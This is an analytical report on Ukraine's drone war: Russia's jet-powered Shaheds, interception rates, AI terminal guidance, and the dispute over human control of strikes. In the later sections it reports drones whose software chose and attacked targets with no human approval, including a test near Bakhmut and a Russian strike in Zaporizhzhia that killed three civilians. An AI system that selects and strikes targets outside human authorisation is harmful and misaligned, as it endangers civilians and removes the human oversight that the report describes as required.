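Russia responded by making its drones faster. Its newer Gerans have a jet engine instead of a propeller and reach about 400 km/h, while SkyFall advertises just over 300 km/h for its P1-SUN interceptor. At that speed, the interceptor cannot catch a jet from behind. It has to start ahead of the jet and meet it as it passes, which gives the pilot very little time. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reported that faster drones could also cut gun crews' reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds.

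Ukraine had some warning of jet-powered drones, because its interceptors had shot down several on 30 November 2025, for the first time, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's interceptor drone downs Russia's jet-propelled Shahed UAV in historic first* (2025). By April 2026, commanders estimated that 15% to 20% of Shaheds had jet engines. At 6,500 launches a month, that would mean about 1,000 to 1,300 jet-powered drones, but Harasym and colleagues counted only about 350 in June. The commanders may have been describing their own sector.

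The increase after June is much clearer. Russia launched about 1,500 jet-powered drones in July and more than 2,500 in August (the August figure is from Murdoch, *Ukraine is testing four new drone interceptors as Russia floods its skies*, 2026). Russia also began attacking Kyiv throughout the day, a few drones at a time. On 27 August the city had 13 air-raid alerts totalling 15 hours, according to Meduza's *Why Russia's jet-powered 'Geran' drones are so hard to shoot down* (2026).

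Meduza reported that Ukraine was shooting down 95% to 98% of propeller-driven Shaheds in the winter. Ukraine stopped 88% of all drones on 27 August and 79% four days later. The rate fell partly because Russia was launching more jet-powered drones, which made up more than half of the total over four days at the end of August. An unnamed Ukrainian official told the Wall Street Journal that the country had only a few hundred interceptors able to catch the newest Gerans and needed thousands.

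The interception rate for jet-powered drones alone was far lower. Ukraine intercepted about 55% of the 2,730 that Russia launched in September, according to Zelensky's figures in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026). Katola (2026) reported in *From laser to F-16 cannon* that about a third got through in October. By 6 December Mykhailo Drapatyi, now Ukraine's commander-in-chief, was claiming an interception rate of at least 80%. He said ordinary Shaheds were "no longer a problem for us" because Ukraine stopped 95% to 100% of them, depending on the weather.

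Interception rates for single days can be misleading. NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) reported a rate of 84% on one day at the end of September, when the average for the month was about 55%. But the improvement since then has lasted for weeks. Vivdych's *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (2026) reported rates of 77% for jets and 91% for other drones during one week in late November. The 91% figure is below the range Drapatyi gave a week later.

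Vivdych also reported how many drones Ukraine failed to stop that week, which gives a less encouraging result:

- **September:** 45% of 2,730 jets is about 1,230 that got through in a month.
- **Late November:** 255 jets got through in a week, or about 1,090 over 30 days.

The interception rate rose by 22 percentage points, but the number of jets getting through fell by only about a ninth because Russia was launching many more of them, about 1,100 that week if 255 was 23% of the total. One week may not be typical, and the November count covers only jets that Ukraine shot down, so some of the 255 may have crashed or lost their way. Even so, a higher interception rate does not mean that cities are much safer. The United Nations found that the civilian death toll in October 2026 was 95% higher than a year earlier, though ballistic missiles caused some of those deaths.

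All the interception rates come from the Ukrainian side, which has reasons to report success. For example, units can now earn five times the usual reward points for shooting down a jet. But officials also published the poor September figure, and Drapatyi called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation".

The improvement also relies on expensive aircraft. Drapatyi said American-made F-16 fighter jets accounted for 40% of the jet-powered drones Ukraine brought down, and that missiles for the F-16s were in short supply. Some pilots use the aircraft's cannon instead. Cheap interceptors had largely solved the cost problem for propeller-driven Shaheds, but jet-powered drones have partly brought it back. Ukraine has also tried a laser, but a presidential adviser said it was too early to discuss mass production.

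Ukraine is developing faster interceptors and had four models in field tests by the end of August. In September, a new version of Wild Hornets' Sting interceptor shot down jet-powered drones for the first time. That month Zelensky announced that another new interceptor had hit a jet-powered drone in a test, but said some aspects of controlling it still needed work (Taradiuk, 2026, *Ukraine has 'successfully tested' new interceptor against Russian jet-powered drones, Zelensky says*).

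Crews also depend on their communications. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) warned in October that interruptions to Starlink, the satellite internet service, threatened the recent progress. Bad weather is also a problem, because pilots who steer by camera need to see the target. It was wet when Sabbagh visited the Arbalet crew, and Shaheds can fly above clouds that hide them from interceptor pilots. Developers are working on interceptors that steer themselves for part of the flight.

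## Letting software finish the attack: machine vision and autonomy

In Sabbagh's three main dispatches, people choose the targets and steer the drones. The Achilles pilots flew their drones by camera, over a radio or cable link, until impact, and Buhan and Daos guided their Arbalet by hand into Russian reconnaissance drones. Other reporters, including some at Reuters, the Kyiv Independent and the New York Times, have described software that can take over part of this work.

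The dispatches show why an army would want software to finish the attack. Radio links fail, pilots waste drones while learning, crews are exhausted and there are too few infantry. Software that steers only the last few hundred metres can help with lost links and training. It does little for the shortage of people, because someone still has to fly each drone to within sight of its target.

### How terminal guidance works

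The pilot flies the drone as usual until the target appears on the screen, then marks it while the video link still works. From then on, software on the drone looks for the same object in each camera image and steers towards it. The drone can keep going after the link drops, so a jammer near the target may take effect too late. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares this tracking to the focus tracking that good digital cameras have had for years.

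Forces News, a British military news outlet, defines the terminal phase as the last 500 metres. An FPV drone flying at 60mph covers that distance in about 19 seconds, and its radio link is often worst during that time.

Simple systems follow a patch of the image and can lose the target when it passes through shadow or under trees. Better ones use target recognition software, which developers train on many labelled pictures until it can classify a shape as probably a truck or a tank. It can then find the same truck again when the light changes. The software can also highlight something the pilot has missed, and the pilot still decides whether to attack it.

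Terrain navigation helps a drone find its way when jammers block satellite navigation. Euromaidan Press (2026) described the Ukrainian defence ministry's version, in which software compares roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images to work out where the drone is. This can bring a drone to the right area without choosing a target.

A drone may have all of these functions and still not be fully autonomous. Under the US Department of Defense's definition, an autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention, however simple or advanced its software is. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Ukraine had no legal definition of autonomy in early 2025, and its soldiers often called any uncrewed machine "autonomous". A report of an autonomous drone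 in Ukraine may therefore describe a drone with only terminal guidance.

### Early failures and the turn to cable

Russia's Lancet-3 was one of the first drones in the war with machine vision. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle but veered off at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, about one in 200 of the drones it built.

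The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) found that neither army was using such drones at scale. Both had difficulties with machine learning in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to fibre optic drones instead. One Ukrainian manufacturer, after almost two years of tests, called the technology "raw". It worked better on fixed-wing drones than on the small quadcopters used at the front, which had trouble following moving targets.

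Bohdan, a pilot with Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, gave Euromaidan Press much the same assessment after his unit tested an AI targeting system. He said it performed badly against moving targets, such as a vehicle on uneven ground. Both the pilot's and the manufacturer's accounts are good evidence, since neither man had anything to gain by criticizing the technology.

Parked aircraft are an easier target, and Ukraine reported more success with them. According to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*, Ukrainian officials said software took over when drones lost their signal during the Spiderweb raid on Russian aircraft in June 2025. Russia later painted its planes differently and laid tyres on them to confuse image recognition.

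### The pilot "Mex" and the $70 module

Pavlov and Hunder (2025) reported in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* that by November 2025 Ukraine had rolled out dozens of terminal guidance systems, some of them installed in thousands of drones. A pilot from the 58th brigade with the call sign Mex, who had hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 km away, told them, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it."

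This is one pilot's account of one strike, but it plausibly shows what the software is for. The strike was well beyond the range of the ordinary FPVs in Sabbagh's dispatches.

Mex said his system had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles. If he set a point "2-3 kilometres away from the car during approach", the drone would adjust to the car. He probably meant that he could mark the car while the drone was that far away. If he meant that he could mark a spot well away from the car and let the software find the car, then the software was helping to choose the target. The difference matters a great deal for who is responsible for the strike, though the pilot may hardly notice it in flight.

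The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells vision modules for FPVs for roughly $70. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told the Kyiv Independent that in preliminary results from one brigade, the modules had raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 20% to 80%. CSIS, which interviewed manufacturers and military officials, reported a similar rise, from 10–20% to 70–80%. It noted that a strike only had to land within a "reasonable radius".

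Jajcay's flight statistics give a rough check on the 80% hit rate. If software had rescued every drone his team lost to jamming and each had then hit its target, the team's hit rate would have risen from 43% to 74%. In practice it would have rescued fewer, because some drones lose their link before the pilot has seen a target to mark. Based on these figures, 80% seems too high for a typical brigade, though a skilled one on a good stretch of front could reach it.

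Armies would have reason to fit the modules even if they doubted the manufacturer's numbers, because a module doesn't need to work nearly that well to pay for itself. It adds 14% to the cost of a $500 drone, so it breaks even if the hit rate rises from 20% to about 23%, or from Jajcay's 43% to 49%. Kate Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), suspected that marketing was behind much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

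### Supply roads and interceptors in 2026

The military newsletter Trench Art argued in July 2026 that AI guidance had largely solved the jamming problem that disappointed Jajcay. "Largely" may be too strong, since the software can't help a drone that loses its link too early. But AI guidance has reduced the problem since the summer of 2025, and it has spread to larger drones. In March 2026 Ukrainian soldiers near Pokrovsk were testing the HX-2, a combat drone from the German company Helsing, according to DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026).

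Mid-range drones took the technology to Russia's supply roads. Trench Art's *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026) reported in May that Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps was flying so many Hornets, drones with a six-foot wingspan, that they sometimes crossed paths. It described them as "autonomously" hunting supply trucks as far as 100 miles behind the front. That word does not make clear whether a crew member approved each target. Approval matters because civilian drivers may also use these roads, and a lorry full of food can look the same to a camera as one full of shells.

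Recognition was still unreliable early in the year. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see. The founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company that works with Ukraine, was more optimistic, saying its model identified Russian targets with over 80% certainty. That figure is a developer's claim, and a model can be very certain of an identification that is wrong.

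Interceptors are a more promising use. A Shahed has no one on board and looks like little else in the night sky, so the software has less to tell apart, and it can react to a swerve or a gust of wind faster than a pilot can. But DroneXL (2026) reported in June that SkyFall, which makes the P1-SUN, counted only dozens of AI-assisted strikes since November among thousands of interceptions. SkyFall had trained the system on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions.

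Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced a more automated system in *Next-generation interceptors*. It said the technology automates 95% of the interception, from launch to the destruction of a Shahed, and had worked in combat in the Kharkiv region. The 95% measures how much of the process is automatic, and the ministry didn't report what share of Shaheds the system destroys. A person still selects the target and gives the order to attack, so the system is not fully autonomous.

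### The Ukrainian "Terminator mode" test

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), published on 10 June, was the first of two reports of drones killing without human approval. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said a military unit had tested ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. The drones flew to a section of the front and switched to what he called "terminator mode", in which they attacked whatever they found. Futurism quoted him as saying there was "no connection to the drone at all", not even video.

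Drones with human pilots then inspected the area. Kokhanovskyy said the targets hit included "a couple of soldiers and one truck". He said that he was not there, according to the Ukrainian site Glavnoe, and that the army never used the system more widely.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) noted in August that Kyiv had not confirmed the test, so the evidence is one man's second-hand account. An inspection afterwards could show two bodies and a damaged truck, but in a heavily contested area it might not show which weapon had hit them. Kokhanovskyy also wants Ukraine to loosen its rules and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors, as Small Wars Journal reported in June, so he benefits if people think the technology works. But he also said the army never adopted the system, which does little to promote it. The test may well have happened,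 but nobody has published footage or documents that prove the drones killed anyone.

### The Zaporizhzhia petrol station

In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert described a Russian drone that flew in groups, chose its own targets and struck without an operator's authorisation. The Institute for the Study of War cited reports that Russia was launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed* attributes similar abilities to a Russian drone called the V2U. If these accounts are right, Russian software may have been choosing targets for a year before anyone linked it to particular deaths.

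On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that one of the drones had been fully autonomous. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that article, lists the evidence from Ukrainian officials and the experts who examined the wreckage. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the six or so in the group was transmitting. They carried small Nvidia computers. The computer in the drone that killed the three people was unencrypted, so the experts could read the code and see what kinds of object the drone was meant to attack.

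People had still chosen the target area, a civilian petrol station in a city. The software then had to pick a final target there, probably propane tanks. According to The Insider, the drone could not get around a nearby building and exploded beside it. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop". That is accurate for the last stage of the flight, but nothing in the evidence suggests that the software selected the three people as a target. They died when the drone missed something else.

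The deaths are well established, and the missing antennas are good evidence that no pilot was steering at the end. The account of how the software chose its target is less certain, because it depends on code that only Ukrainian experts are known to have examined. The Times reporters photographed computers in the wreckage of two other drones, not the one that killed the three people. Meduza includes no response from Russia.

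In the same article, Mykhailo Fedorov, by then the former defence minister, admitted that Ukrainian forces were running their own tests in Russian-annexed Crimea of systems that select targets independently. He had no obvious reason to invent this, so his statement is stronger evidence of Ukraine's intentions than Kokhanovskyy's story. No one had reported any deaths from those tests.

### The dispute over human control

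Ukraine's stated rule is that a human, not AI, must make any decision to strike. Small Wars Journal describes the rule more strictly, as a ban on using AI in the final stage of an interception. Taken literally, that would forbid the terminal guidance already installed in thousands of Ukrainian drones, so the first version, which lets software steer a drone but not choose its target, is probably closer to what the rule means. Fedorov's tests don't necessarily break the rule if Ukraine treats testing a weapon as different from using one, though a test in occupied Crimea may well endanger people.

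The first argument for more autonomy is that it could save Ukrainian soldiers' lives. Russia's Rubikon units hunt drone pilots, and a drone that can navigate by itself could take off from much farther back. A Ukrainian developer called Walrus told Euromaidan Press that one operator could direct strikes on several targets at once, which would greatly help an army so short of people. Azhnyuk hoped that full autonomy could multiply Ukraine's FPV forces "by a factor of 100", though he thought mass deployment was a long way off. Human control can also be less careful than it sounds, since a mortar crew cannot call back a shell and an exhausted pilot with a grainy picture makes mistakes.

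A mortar crew at least chooses where its shell will land, whereas a drone that searches an area may attack anyone in it. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that Ukrainian software could tell a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Wounded soldiers and those trying to surrender would also be at risk. There are still civilians at the front, too. Such a drone would have detected the woman who led her cows to pasture under anti-drone netting in the Donetsk region as little more than a moving human figure.

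Responsibility also becomes harder to trace. The laws of war require someone to judge whether a target is military and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. Small Wars Journal warns that when software chooses the target, it is less clear whether the engineer, the manufacturer, the commander or the state should answer for it. There may be no operator's log or video to examine. Zaporizhzhia was partly an exception because investigators could read the drone's computer, but encryption would have prevented that. Ukraine encrypts its own drone software to stop Russia from copying it.

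Autonomy can provide much of its military benefit while humans still choose the targets. Terminal guidance already gets a drone through jamming near its target, and CSIS found that crews could learn to use autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. Full autonomy would add the most where the link fails before a pilot can see the target, or where there are too few pilots. Those are serious problems for Ukraine, but they don't justify letting drones choose people to attack when the software cannot tell a soldier from a civilian.

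Attitudes may be changing anyway. Ukrainian officials were talking to defence companies about relaxing the ban, according to Tom's Hardware. United Nations discussions had produced no binding rules by August. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) feared that battlefield incentives would remove humans from targeting completely. In *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, Kakissis (2026) reported in October that Zelensky had warned AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.
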